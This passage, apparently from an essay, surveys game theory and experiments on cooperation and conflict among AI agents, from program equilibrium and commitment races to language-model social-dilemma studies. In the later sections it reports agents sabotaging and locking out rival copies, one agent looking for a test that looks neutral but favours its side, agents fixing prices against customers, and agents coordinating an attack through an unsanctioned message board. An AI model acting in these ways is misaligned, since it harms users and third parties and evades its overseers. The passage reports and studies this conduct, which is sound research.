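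Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple agents that never learned. The simple agents' probabilities of cooperating depended only on what had happened in the previous round, and the researchers drew these probabilities at random. They didn't tell the learning agents whom they were facing, so each had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

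Learning agents trained in this way came to cooperate with one another across ten repetitions of the experiment. When the researchers removed the simple agents, the learning agents defected. They also defected when the researchers kept the simple agents but told the learning agents at the start of each game what kind of opponent they had.

Weis and colleagues explain these results with a mechanism they tested step by step. They first trained an agent against only the simple agents, and it learned to find a good response to each of them within a single game. They then stopped its training and paired it with a new learning agent, which learned to extort it. Because the first agent adapted to whatever opponent it met, the new one could get it to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two such extortionists against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation until both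 cooperated.

McAvoy and colleagues note that two extortionists end up defecting, which seems to contradict this, but they are discussing agents with fixed strategies. Two copies of the extortion strategy described above never cooperate again once both have defected. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could still adapt during a game and change through further training, so each could respond to the other's pressure.

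The result also depended on the training method. In one method, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds before every move, a limited form of foresight that the researchers designed. The other method, a standard form of reinforcement learning without such simulations, also led to cooperation in the main experiment, so cooperation there didn't require explicit lookahead. But in the step-by-step test, the extortionists trained by the standard method at first moved towards cooperation, then in some repetitions fell back into defection.

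The researchers supplied no rule of retaliation and no preference for fairness, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the work on enforcers that enforcement can arise without a plan. But they did choose the mixture of opponents, which was essential to the result. A similar mixture might arise by accident in a world with many kinds of AI, but perhaps not in one with four nearly identical models.

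Better information about opponents could also remove the effect. Axelrod's argument requires agents to recognise a partner they have met before, so they can respond to what it did. But in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, telling agents their opponent's type in advance led to defection, because they no longer had to adapt during play, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be pushed towards cooperation. AIs that could read each other's code might have the same problem, unless they used this ability to make binding agreements.

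The fixed length of the games raises a further doubt, because in theory agents that know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in any round. Weis and colleagues chose a fixed length for convenience and say that networks this small behave as though the game had no end, but a more capable agent might count the rounds. Axelrod expected that participants with foresight could speed up the evolution of cooperation if they understood how it works. In this game, however, a little more foresight could make cooperation break down.

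## Whether far-sighted AIs can make agreements that bind

An AI that can count the rounds of a game may also be able to change the game before it starts. It could publish the program that will choose its moves, show a rival its code or plans, hand the decision to a mediator, or sign a contract with penalties. Tools like these can make its promises and threats credible, giving others reason to believe it will carry them out. Selection is unlikely to produce these tools by itself, because an AI gains nothing from publishing a program unless somebody reads it and responds.

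Binding agreements matter most where retaliation can't work. Nuclear war is an example because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, it would happen only once.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described what he called program equilibrium, an idea several game theorists had anticipated. Each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and the programs read each other's code before choosing their moves.

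In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, A and B get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both submit this program: cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect. Both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets 1 at best. The same holds for A, so neither gains by switching programs, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round between AIs that don't care about the future.

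This equilibrium is fragile because the programs must match exactly. An extra space or a renamed variable in one of them makes both defect. AIs from different developers would have very different code even if both were willing to cooperate, so researchers have looked for programs that can recognise when a differently written program will cooperate.

In one approach, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Löb's theorem, which Tivy cites as an obstacle to an AI trusting its successor, keeps two such programs from getting stuck waiting for each other. Loosely, the theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". It follows from the code that if this statement has a proof, the programs will find it and cooperate.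 By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited time to search. Nobody knows how to prove such a thing about a large neural network.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another approach, a program that cooperates immediately with a probability of, say, 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level cooperates immediately, after about 100 levels on average. Each level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects averages only 1.04 against Oesterheld's program. Raising the probability to 10% shortens the chain to about ten levels, but lets a defector average 1.4.

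None of this makes cooperation inevitable. If A's program always defects, B can't do better than defect too. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, standard learning algorithms have ended up in this equilibrium of mutual defection in experiments with program games. The theory assumes that whoever submits the programs has the foresight to choose good ones.

Programs can also enforce unfair terms. A could submit a program that cooperates two thirds of the time if B's program always cooperates, and never otherwise. B would average 2 by complying and get at most 1 by refusing. A would average about 3.7 if B complied.

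### Whether the code is the real code

All these programs require A to be able to tell that the code it reads is the code B runs, and the discussion of mergers left open how it could. B could display a harmless program while a different one controls its factories. A and B might avoid the problem by building a new machine together, checking every part, loading it with an agreed program and giving it control of the disputed resources. A would then no longer need to know what B runs elsewhere, though it would still have to worry about anything B had kept back.

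A could also test B by running a copy of it in a simulation. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test and changed how the engine ran, and an AI might also recognise a test and behave differently. But if B can't tell a test from a real situation, testing can deter it from cheating.

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the trust game. A can give B $10, which becomes $30 when B receives it, and B can return as much as it likes. Normally B would keep everything, so A gives nothing. Suppose instead that, with probability *p*, A first runs a copy of B and gives only if the copy returns $15. The rest of the time, A gives without checking. If B always returns half, it ends up with $15, whereas if it always keeps everything, it averages $30(1 − *p*), which is less than $15 when *p* is above one half. Random checks can therefore replace a promise,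 though A must be able to obtain a true copy of B, and B must decide how likely it is to be the copy. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate that probability.

Openness can also be dangerous, since code that proves B's strength may show A how to defeat B. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the work on conditional commitments to cases where agents have private information, by letting them set conditions on what they disclose. For example, B might reveal its military strength only to a program that can't use the information to attack.

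Two AIs could also bind themselves gradually, by taking turns to give up some of their options, with each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Game theorists call this disarmament. An AI's step might be a line of code that lowers the maximum probability with which it can choose to attack. The steps must be ordered so that neither side is ever better off stopping halfway. When players can only give up options entirely, deciding whether such an order exists is NP-hard, so no known method handles every large case in a reasonable time.

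### The conflicts that would remain

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs, has asked how much of this conflict capable AIs would avoid without help. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies Fearon's puzzle about war to AIs, calling a conflict costly if every AI involved would have preferred some other outcome.

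The centre argues that commitment and disclosure can prevent some of these conflicts if the AIs are good enough at both. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the introduction to the same series, describes two obstacles. First, while several AIs are just becoming powerful, strategic pressure may make it risky to adopt technologies that would help them cooperate, such as ways to inspect each other's code. Second, an AI can't fully simulate a rival as large as itself without a great deal of spare computing power. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because the rival may have become harder to analyse too.

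Even with perfect commitment and disclosure, AIs could still miscoordinate. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, another of the centre's articles, argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to reach a deal in the Cuban missile crisis. In the land-and-sea merger, one reasonable rule gave B 34 units of sea and another gave it 42. If A offers 34 and B has bound itself to refuse anything below 42, they fight. B might have bound itself to avoid exploitation, or picked up the habit in training. The two AIs could also begin with different beliefs about how often rivals bluff, and no rule of rationality determines which beliefs are right.

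Such standards can vary widely among people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers are usually 42–48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. People also seem to cooperate less with those from other cultures than with those from their own, though the article treats this as weak evidence because mistrust of strangers could explain it.

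AIs could try to agree on a standard of fairness before they bargain. But each possible standard favours one of them, so choosing a standard is another bargaining problem, and so is choosing a method for choosing one. According to the article, sufficiently reasonable AIs might settle the question by argument, but developers can't count on getting AIs like that.

Developers may be better placed than the AIs to settle which number to use, because they know less. A developer that can't tell whether its AI will be in A's position or B's has little reason to prefer 34 to 42, but a strong reason to want both AIs to use the same number. Developers could train their AIs to have compatible standards, or build one joint system.

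A preference for conflict is harder to deal with. Suppose A and B dispute 100 units and each can expect 40 from a war. If each cared only about its own units, it would need at least 40 to accept peace. If each also counts every unit the other holds as a loss of half a unit to itself, it needs at least about 47. If each counts the other's units as a full loss, only an equal split will do. If each counts them as a double loss, each needs more than 53, so there is no contract that both would prefer to a war.

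### The race to commit first

Commitment can also cause wars. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out.

Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units. War would destroy 40 units and leave each side with 30 on average, so an AI that hasn't committed will accept a share of 40 rather than fight.

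| | B stays flexible | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A commits to 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Each AI gains by committing if the other stays flexible, and by staying flexible if the other has committed. If neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits half the time. They then go to war a quarter of the time and average 45 units each, when they could have had 50 each.

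Faster verification makes it less likely that two AIs will both commit, but a race to commit first makes it more likely. Suppose verification takes a day, and each AI would commit at a random moment within a ten-day period unless it learned that the other had already done so. The chance that both commit is 19%. But each AI wants to be first, so both have a reason to move earlier. If the ten days shrink to two and verification still takes a day, the chance rises to 75%.

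A possible remedy is for each AI to demand 60 units unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But if B can see that A will back down, B does best by demanding 60 unconditionally. Since A can work this out, it may refuse to make its own demand conditional.

The centre's preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In one of its examples, two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor make incompatible demands of 50% and 80%. Under their original programs, one of them would then set off a doomsday device. They could instead keep their demands but add a clause that if the demands clash, each will try to take over without such a device. Neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

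An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, which gives threats a less harmful target. For instance, A might give in to threats against a worthless statue just as readily as to threats against people it protects. If the statue is easier for B to attack, B will threaten it instead, and if bargaining fails, only the statue is lost.

However, making war less destructive can encourage AIs to demand more. Suppose the two AIs in the table agree on a clause that cuts the destruction from 40 units to 12. If both commit, each now gets 44, which is more than the 40 it would get by giving way. Committing is then better whatever the other does, so they always fight and get 44 each, slightly less than the 45 they averaged before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, AIs will therefore join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands.

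The centre expects AIs to use these improvements by default, but thinks developers could rule them out by accident. As a precaution, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, to test whether current language models can use mechanisms that work in theory. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, except that whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so undercutting by a dollar always pays until both are at $2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, each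 of three players can put in one unit, which grows by half before all three share it equally.

| Dilemma | All cooperate | All defect | One defects on cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | 3 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | 6 for naming $4, 2 for naming $5 |
| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | 20 for the trustee, 0 for the investor |
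| Public goods | 1.5 each | 1 each | 2 for the free rider, 1 for each of the others |

They compared four ways of changing these games:

- Repetition keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The models see the last three rounds.
- Reputation gives each player new partners every round and shows the partners' recent history. A fuller version also traces what happened to those partners' earlier partners.
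- Mediation lets players delegate their move. A typical mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all delegate, and defects for those who delegated if anyone didn't.
- Contracts move payoffs between players. If the prisoner's dilemma contract makes anyone who cheats a cooperator pay it 2, the cheat ends up with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

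For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, provided that the fuller version of reputation is used and further rounds are likely enough. They also noted that it remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions from matches between all combinations of models. On their scale, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

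They then simulated pressure to optimise. Over 1,000 steps, models that scored well took a growing share of the population and the share of models that scored badly shrank, as might happen if users kept switching to whichever model worked best.

| Mechanism | Average with equal shares | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, recent history | 0.321 | not calculated |
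| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Selection eliminated GPT-4o, which cooperated in about half its decisions outside the public goods game. With a mechanism, selection instead removed models that used it badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. The models didn't learn during the simulation, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new models to exploit the rules.

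A model's score also depends on which other models it plays against. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score in the mixed population but finished second from last once the population had changed. Across all four games with contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is possible because contracts can transfer payoffs between players. Claude averaged only 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

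The most surprising result is how poorly reputation worked. The models cooperated less when they had more history to go on. They also cooperated less when further rounds were more likely, although in theory that should have encouraged cooperation. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Their written reasoning often mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended.

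In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that mechanisms may differ in how easily an agent can see how they change its incentives. A contract states the new incentives, whereas a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret the record. He stresses that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, so a reputation system that let agents agree on what counts as bad behaviour might have done much better.

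He also reports early work on cooperation between similar agents, which some decision theorists propose as the solution for near-copies. Models generally cooperated more when the researchers gave them a higher score for similarity to their opponent. But they responded to random scores much as they did to scores from a meaningful test, and they tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. An AI that cooperates on such weak grounds would be easy to cheat.

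These experiments are good evidence that existing models can use a well-built mechanism for selfish reasons. They are much weaker evidence about powerful AIs, because all six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers' software carried out every contract, so no model could refuse to pay.

### Whether intelligence is enough

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and argues that no agent acquires this simply by becoming more capable. The paper disagrees with the view that very intelligent AIs might cooperate because they would see what conflict wastes and could design better contracts than people can.

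Their target is AI that developers train and test against a world that doesn't respond. They imagine competing AI booking systems in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job well. The more an AI exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason those agents have to change that behaviour.

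A superintelligence might be able to predict these responses. Trivedi and colleagues reply that deploying it would create unprecedented situations, that others would react to its predictions, and that there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. These are reasonable doubts about detailed forecasts, but two AIs could sign a treaty without one. A stronger objection is that prediction doesn't settle which equilibrium to choose. In the commitment race, both AIs can know that 60–40 and 40–60 are equilibria and still go to war over which one to adopt.

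They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperation without anyone planning it. That has happened under particular conditions, such as when partners deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise and punish one another. AI systems often deal anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. These obstacles are less of a problem for five great powers that all know one another than for billions of small agents.

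CoopEval supports part of their argument, because capable models defected whenever they had no mechanism for cooperating, such as a mediator or a contract. But it also shows that capability helps once a mechanism is available. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the worst at using mediators and contracts, and a single well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. Intelligence may therefore be very useful for writing agreements but not enough to bring them about. Showing that it is enough would require AIs that set up such mechanisms unprompted, whereas in CoopEval the researchers provided the procedure for proposing and voting.

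Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion applies less clearly to AIs trained among other adapting agents. They recommend a similar approach, including tests against opponents that respond and institutions designed alongside the AIs.

### Who would build and guard the mechanisms

For ordinary commercial agents, the company that runs a marketplace can supply the mechanism. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing what it requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests. He also wants to know whom a mechanism harms, since a contract that helps two AIs keep their word can also help them collude against people. Powerful AIs may have no company or government above them, so they would need an enforcer they could all trust.

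| Mechanism | What someone must provide | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A way to recognise partners | A partner returns under a new name, or destroys its rival |
| Reputation | A shared record of conduct | Someone falsifies the record |
| Readable programs | A machine that runs exactly the published code | Its builder leaves a back door |
| Mediation | A party that acts for everyone who delegates | It controls all their moves |
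| Contracts | A court that can detect breaches and collect penalties | It can't collect from the strongest party |

Readable programs need the least supervision, because once a trustworthy machine is running them, nobody has to decide whether to punish a violation. But somebody has to build that machine, and each AI will want to inspect the other's work on it.

A contract needs an enforcer for as long as it lasts. Suppose two AIs divide 100 units equally, and either could gain 30 by breaking the agreement, with a 60% chance that a court would notice. If an AI that is caught loses its deposit but keeps the 30, the deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than 30/0.6 = 50 units. Each AI would have to deposit more than its whole share, so the court would hold more than the 100 units in dispute.

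The guard must also stay strong enough to enforce the agreement if one party grows more powerful. In the power-shift example, B could prevent a war by promising A 60 units, but only if A believed that somebody could still enforce the promise after B had grown. A guard that strong would be close to a singleton, like the strongest version of Hendrycks's AI Leviathan.

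## How present AI agents behave towards one another

In CoopEval, most language models defected when they had no mechanism for cooperating and largely cooperated once they had contracts or a mediator. Other experiments give agents weaker mechanisms or none, and some of the most useful evidence comes from agents that clashed or worked together outside any designed game. This evidence shows how agents behave under present training and how much that behaviour varies between models, but it can't show what powerful AIs would do with lasting power, because none of these agents could win or lose it.

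### Reasoning models and the textbook answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four reasoning models with models from the same companies that answer straight away.

In the public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. Each model played 100 single-round games of this kind and 100 of a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated.

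| Models (without / with reasoning) | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% |

Cooperation falls in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changes, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperates even without reasoning, so a company's training methods may matter at least as much as whether its models reason. Li and Shirado also reduced cooperation within a single model. When they made GPT-4o write out fifteen steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33% of games.

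Game theory textbooks give defection as the answer when there is only one round, and the models may have defected because they recognised the game from their training data. These results therefore don't necessarily mean that reasoning makes a model greedy. A model that defects in a single round might still keep a treaty with a partner it expected to meet again.

Li and Shirado's repeated version, in which groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be, is more informative. All-GPT-4o groups contributed almost every time and gained 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups contributed about a fifth of the time and gained 740. (The totals appear to count only what contributing added, which is at most 4,000 points for a group.) In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started with a contribution rate of 95% and o1 with 20%, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%.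 Within mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less. Selection could therefore favour o1 within each mixed group while making the groups poorer.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models punished others. In one game, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player that had robbed somebody else. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 59%, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

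### Choosing to live under penalties

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to be subject to enforcement. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins either a group that allows rewards and punishments or one that doesn't, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions grow by 60%, and its members share the total equally. Members of the sanctioning group then get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3.

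| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (by the end) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
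| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Llama and GPT-4o nearly always chose the sanctioning group, as people eventually did, but then hardly ever punished anyone. People mostly punished, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

This difference affects how well the order would hold up. In a full group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens compared with one that contributes all 20. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, so the threat would be enough to deter it, and members would spend nothing while everyone obeyed. To get the same effect from rewards alone, each member would have to give away about 15 tokens every round. A member could keep those tokens without suffering for it later, because the researchers shuffled the agents' identities after each round. Llama's groups therefore seem to have relied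 more on goodwill than on enforcement. Each group contained only one model, so the experiment did not test that goodwill against other models.

The o3-mini results complicate the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation. With more reasoning effort, average contributions rose but payoffs fell, probably because punishment destroys tokens. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would each have had if nobody had contributed or punished. But the researchers ran that setting only once, so that result is weak evidence.

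When explaining their choices, agents whose cooperation declined were much more likely than the cooperative ones to mention the Nash equilibrium. This fits the suspicion that some models were repeating textbook answers. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and the wording for Llama and o1-mini, each model behaved much as before. All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones.

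### Groups of sixty-four

Results for four or seven agents may not hold for hundreds. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write each strategy once, as a short program, and then ran the programs against each other in groups of up to 256. Willis and colleagues asked for some strategies that served the group and others that served the player itself. Each program received the number of players who had cooperated in the last round but not their identities, so it couldn't single out a defector.

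Gemini and GPT wrote very different selfish programs from the same instruction. In a public goods game, Gemini's programs cooperated enough to do fairly well even when everyone used them, while groups dominated by GPT's came close to the worst possible result.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each had a model and an instruction, and who tended to copy whoever earned more. After 2,000 generations, results differed greatly by group size. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

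| Game | Groups of 4: users choosing the common good | Welfare | Groups of 64: users choosing the common good | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that can run out | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because each contribution in the public goods game doubles before the group shares it, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes contain only cooperators, who do so well that others copy them. If half of all users choose the common good, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but practically no group of 64 will.

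In CoopEval, the same kind of selection made cooperation nearly universal once the models had contracts or repeated play. Competition between agents can therefore favor either cooperation or defection, depending on whether anything penalizes defection. The result for groups of four is mildly encouraging for a world with a few great powers, which would also know who had cheated them. But the simulation selects among instructions from users, so it can't show what AIs would do with goals of their own.

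### Rival teams

Rivalry with outsiders can increase cooperation inside a group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with repeated prisoner's dilemmas among six copies of a small model. In the first version, each agent played for itself against all the others. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the rival team. In the third, they were also in teams but played against both teammates and rivals.

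| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third version, which Tonini and Galke attribute to the combination of repeated play and team rivalry. But most of the increase came from matches between teammates, and the instructions had also changed. Agents without a team were told to maximise their own score, while agents in the third version were told to maximise their team's score too.

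With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, sharing a team score removes much of the dilemma between teammates. They earn their team 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent that cares only about the team's score does best by cooperating with a teammate whatever the teammate does. The experiment is decent evidence that shared goals produce cooperation inside a bloc, but it gives little reason to expect peace between blocs. Phi-4 cooperated least, at 13%, when it had only rivals to play.

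### One agent that changes the others' minds

Agents can also persuade one another to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote on the team's move. Teams of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, cooperated 24.8% of the time.

Hsing and colleagues then gave one copy extra training on conversations in which a larger model argued for cooperation. Replacing one member of a team with this copy raised cooperation to 62.2% in scenarios that had not appeared in its training. With five trained copies, cooperation reached 95.6%. It was 31% with five copies that had received the same amount of training on general reasoning, so the difference came from the content of the training.

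When the researchers removed three trained agents from teams that had settled into cooperation, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5%, so part of the effect persisted without them. But the remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, so they may just have been repeating what had worked.

To test whether the arguments mattered, Hsing and colleagues let the trained agents announce their votes but give no reasons. Cooperation fell to 38% with one trained agent and only reached 50% with four. The 50% is odd, because four agents who always voted to cooperate would win every vote in a team of five. It may be an average of one team that always cooperated and another that never did, in which case the test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the votes.

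Persuasion is just as effective at reducing cooperation. A single agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%. Persuasion is less effective in private. In a simulated economy where 100 agents traded in pairs, untrained agents completed about 35% of their trades with each other, and this rose only to 38% when half the population was trained in persuasion.

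These models were easy to persuade, presumably because they had no firm preference about the points. An AI that cared a lot about what it could lose would probably be harder to persuade. The experiments are more relevant to the early period, when many agents have weak or unsettled goals and a few persuasive agents could lead the rest towards cooperation or away from it.

### Three agents, one program

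Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the conflicts in earlier sections. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use, and at first no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

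With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. What varied was how the conflict ended, and the possible endings resemble the three outcomes on a tiny scale. Sometimes one agent locked the others out, which made it a sort of singleton. Sometimes all three agreed to a truce. Sometimes the fight was still going when time ran out, as in a stable conflict. (There was also a fourth ending, in which all but one agent simply gave up.)

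Anthropic reports that 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the newest of these models, ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. If so, some lasting conflicts between agents come from poor understanding, and better models would avoid them.

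But greater ability also made it easier to use force. The two Mythos models often locked the others out first, then reversed this and negotiated. An agent couldn't do this if its first move had destroyed its opponent.

In several runs the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to test which version of the program performed best and keep the winner. The agent working in the Rust language looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects more powerful AIs to engage in this kind of bargaining over standards of fairness. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

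The experiment is weaker evidence about AIs whose values really differ. The three agents were the same model with conflicting instructions, and they could give up an instruction without losing anything they would need later. Many of the truces also included a request for a human to step in. Powerful AIs with opposed goals and nobody above them could not give up their goals without loss, and they would have no one to ask to step in.

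### What copies have in common

Other experiments in Anthropic's report show how similarly copies of a model can behave. In one, 18 of 30 agents gave their part of a shared project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, although some decision theorists expect near-copies to cooperate.

Similarity between agents can also make scarcity worse. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, each flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

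In a market game, the agents cooperated at their customers' expense. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They matched each other's prices to the penny even without a private channel, by watching a public list. These agents began cooperating almost at once, whereas the fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany had to learn to do so from experience.

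Giving one agent authority over the rest achieved little when Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a computer game. Some swarms had an appointed chief executive, from whom the other agents were supposed to take assignments, but the games were bad with or without one. Newer models coordinated better than older ones, whose changes often clashed, but most did so by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a lot of shared work with few clashes.

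Anthropic also tested whether agents can tell when someone is lying, which matters for bargaining because bluffs can cause wars. An agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agents could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. If a rival keeps its weapons secret, an agent might have nothing to check the rival's claims against.

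### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Its agents are more varied than copies in a laboratory. Many run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act for its owner. In February 2026, Md Motaleb Hossen Manik and Ge Wang analysed about 39,000 posts by some 14,500 Moltbook agents. They found that posts containing instructions for other agents were more likely than other posts to draw replies warning against risky behaviour.

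Agents that post warnings about bad behaviour seem to be enforcing a norm, but only weakly. A warning takes very little effort to post and deprives the agent that receives it of nothing, so it may not make bad behaviour any less worthwhile. Owners can also tell their agents what to post, so it is hard to know how much of the disapproval comes from the agents.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

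In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves, unasked, and used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined their coordination in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI with direct access, but only for six days in total.

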